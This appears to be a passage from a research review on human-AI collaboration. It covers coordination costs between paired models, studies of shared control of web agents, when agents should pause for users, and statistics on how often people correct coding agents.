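Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message, after which a second copy of the weaker model took o3's place. This message substantially improved the result, though it could not have contained the full route because o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the weaker models had been talking for a while. The effect of the opening message matters for work with people because the human usually writes it.

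### What coordination costs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 32 tasks and 11 models. The tasks include mazes, questions about family trees, and scheduling. The cost of coordination, as a share of the solo score, is

$$\frac{s_{solo}-s_{pair}}{s_{solo}}$$

Here $s_{solo}$ is the score of one model with all the information, and $s_{pair}$ is the score of two copies that each have half of it. The average loss from splitting the information was about 28%. The loss was largest on tasks about routes and positions. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on puzzles such as scheduling.

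Between 80% and 86% of the total loss appeared only when two models had to combine two partial descriptions by talking to each other. A single model that received both descriptions separately lost at most 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so combining them is not the main difficulty. In failed conversations, models often stated things that neither had seen, or did not ask for facts that only the partner had. They also tended to skip combining what they knew, and to accept the other's answer without checking it.

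Sun and colleagues expanded the models' prompt with an instruction against each of these failures. This recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Since the models did not change, at least that part of the loss came from how they worked together.

Each of three stronger models took turns with GPT-4.1 nano, both starting first and starting second. Letting the stronger model start did not consistently help across these tasks.

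| Stronger partner | Score if it begins | Score if GPT-4.1 nano begins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.728 | 0.718 |

A good first message may matter most when partners must agree on how to name positions, as in a maze. Newer models may lose less than these did, because the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable.

### Taking turns on web pages

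Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CowPilot*, a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share a task on a website. The agent highlights its proposed next step, such as clicking a link, and gives a reason. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can also reject the step, or pause the agent, do part of the task by hand, and press a button to give control back. While the user works, the extension records their clicks and translates them into the agent's own list of actions, so that the agent has a record of what changed.

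They tried this on 27 tasks with two language models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who does the task | Success | Agent's steps per task | Human's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Human alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Human and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Human and Llama | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

A test for synergy needs these three scores. With GPT-4o, the synergy was 6 percentage points, and the human took only 15% of the steps. With Llama, it was −8 points, so the human would have done better without the agent.

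The evidence for synergy is weak, because a 6-point difference on 27 tasks amounts to fewer than two tasks. Three of the researchers also acted as the human, and they presumably knew the agent's weaknesses better than an ordinary user. The saving in effort is clearer, though the step count excludes the time the human spent watching.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used the same agent system in a larger study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, and recorded 20 people doing 20 tasks each. The paper's totals imply that the humans took 35% of the steps, but its averages per task imply about 16%.

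People stepped in when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, or when a page was too complicated for it. They also stepped in because they had left something out of the request. Some had asked for toothpaste, for example, and thought about the brand only when they saw the agent choosing one. Even a perfect agent would need this kind of intervention, since only the user could supply the missing information.

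Users also differed in how they shared control. Some took over briefly early on and then gave control back, while others took over late and finished the task themselves. A third group alternated with the agent often, and a fourth hardly intervened. So when an agent leaves a page half-finished, the user may correct one field and give control back, or may keep control for the rest of the task.

The researchers trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best model was right about 85% of the time, but this makes the task look easier than it is. People intervened at only about 15% of the steps in the test data, so a program that never predicts an intervention would be right equally often. Unlike that program, the model caught some of the interventions. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed interventions and false alarms, was 0.30, compared with 0.26 for a program that predicts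 an intervention at every step.

Sixteen people then used an agent that asked for input only when such a model predicted an intervention. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. Twelve of them had never used the earlier agent, so much of the comparison is between different people.

### Working at the same time instead

Taking turns is not always the best way to share a task. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a person and an agent work on the same document and message each other at any time, and notifies both when the document changes. In 150 sessions, 99 people used it to plan trips, analyse data or write about earlier research for a scientific paper.

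Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research summaries. The study had no condition in which people worked without the agent, so it can't show synergy. Between 21% and 32% of users' actions changed the shared work directly, and the rest were for coordination, such as messages to the agent.

Shao and colleagues also built a version with enforced turns, which locked the user out while the agent acted. They had professional travel planners and data analysts compare the two versions.

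| | Travel, turns | Travel, free | Data, turns | Data, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the result (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.95 | 3.55 | 4.25 |
| Preferred by | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

Each of the two tasks had only 20 comparisons, but the preference was the same in both. Enforced turns seem to annoy people more than they harm the result. A chess player has to wait for the partner's move because it changes the position, but someone planning a trip can look at hotels while the agent compares flights.

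Working freely requires better communication, and the agents were often bad at it. Communication failed in some way in 65% of the sessions with real people, such as when an agent didn't tell the user that it had finished. In 40% of these sessions, the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by ignoring earlier messages and repeating the same question.

Tests with simulated users underestimated how often such teams finish. When a language model played the traveller, the agent and its partner completed 73.5% of the travel plans within the 30-step limit. The same kind of agent completed all of them with real people, because the users made sure the work got done. This is a reason to be cautious about other tests with simulated users.

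### Rules for when an agent should stop

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tries to settle misunderstandings before the agent acts. The agent writes a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before the work starts. For example, a user who wants a laptop charger might know that only the manufacturer's site sells it and change the plan accordingly. This plan serves some of the same purpose as o3's opening message in the maze, except that the human can correct the plan.

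During the task, the user can interrupt the agent and use the same browser by hand, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. The agent can also hand a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA. To limit how often this happens, a written rule lets the agent interrupt only with a question or a request for help, and only after the system's other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues developed this rule by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worth the user's time.

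A user who takes control back may find an action half-finished. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers have to decide whether the agent should stop immediately or finish the current step, and how to undo what it has already done. A hotel booking that has gone through may be harder to undo than a half-written file.

Some agents learn in training to stop before such a point. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trains a model that operates a computer to stop and ask when it lacks information about the user, when the task is ambiguous, or before an irreversible action that the user has not authorized. *Fara-7B* (2025) presents 23 tasks that test whether an earlier model stops in time. In one demonstration, the model searches for a hotel and selects the dates, then stops when a form requires personal details. In another, it fills in a restaurant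 reservation but does not press the final button.

Choices that can easily be undone also matter to users. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that pauses when the user has a preference to express. In one of its examples, OpenAI's Operator, an earlier web agent, adds sparkling water to a shopping basket without asking the user to choose. The evaluation counts a pause as correct only if it comes at the right step, and counts an earlier pause as a false alarm. This is strict, since a question asked one step early may barely inconvenience the user, while one asked after the purchase is useless.

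The conditions for Fara-1.5 don't cover clear, authorized instructions that the agent has reason to think are mistaken. For example, a user might ask for a hotel from 17 to 19 July when the invitation open in the next tab is for June. The agent could book the wrong month by following the instruction, but silently changing the dates would override a user who may want July for another reason. Robots that learn from imperfect orders face the same choice between obeying and correcting, but a web agent can usually ask the user.

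### How often people take a turn

Records of AI use at work suggest that people often correct agents but seldom take over from them. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Of 588 difficulties, 76.0% needed human help and the agent overcame 23.0% by itself. People added context or clarified what they wanted in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took it over in 0.7%, or about four tasks.

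The same pattern appeared in later revisions. Of 354 results that needed substantial changes, the AI revised 75.4% after human feedback, and a human edited the text or code directly in 19.2%. These figures rely on people's memories, which may omit small edits, but they fit Anthropic's finding that users rarely interrupt Claude Code to take the next step themselves.

Counting interruptions alone misses most corrections. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted Claude Code at a rate of 3.5% to 5.2%. Including objections to what the agent had done raises the figure to 50.2% of prompts. Users who left all the coding to the agent objected about as often as the others.

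Code that the agent wrote alone introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when the human and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 when the human wrote alone. People may delegate all the coding on less important projects, so the lower rates may not be due to people writing code themselves.

Developers would like agents to stop more often at certain points. Of the respondents to the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when necessary. 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. People who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want a pause for ambiguous instructions. A single rule for when agents pause would therefore interrupt some developers too often and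 others too late.

The developers in these studies mostly read finished work and explain what is wrong with it, whereas tandem training prepares a model for a partner who may take over mid-sentence and has to write what comes next. A model can work well with one kind of partner and poorly with the other, and none of the studies of tandem training measures how well a model responds to a person's corrections.

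*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) by GitHub's coding agent. In 58%, no human intervened. In the others, the work typically went back and forth twice. After the first intervention, the agent's next stretch of work was 8.4 minutes shorter and took 20.8 fewer steps, but later interventions reduced these only slightly more. Some developers had to correct the agent repeatedly on the same pull request. The study does not establish at what point they would have done better to write the code themselves.
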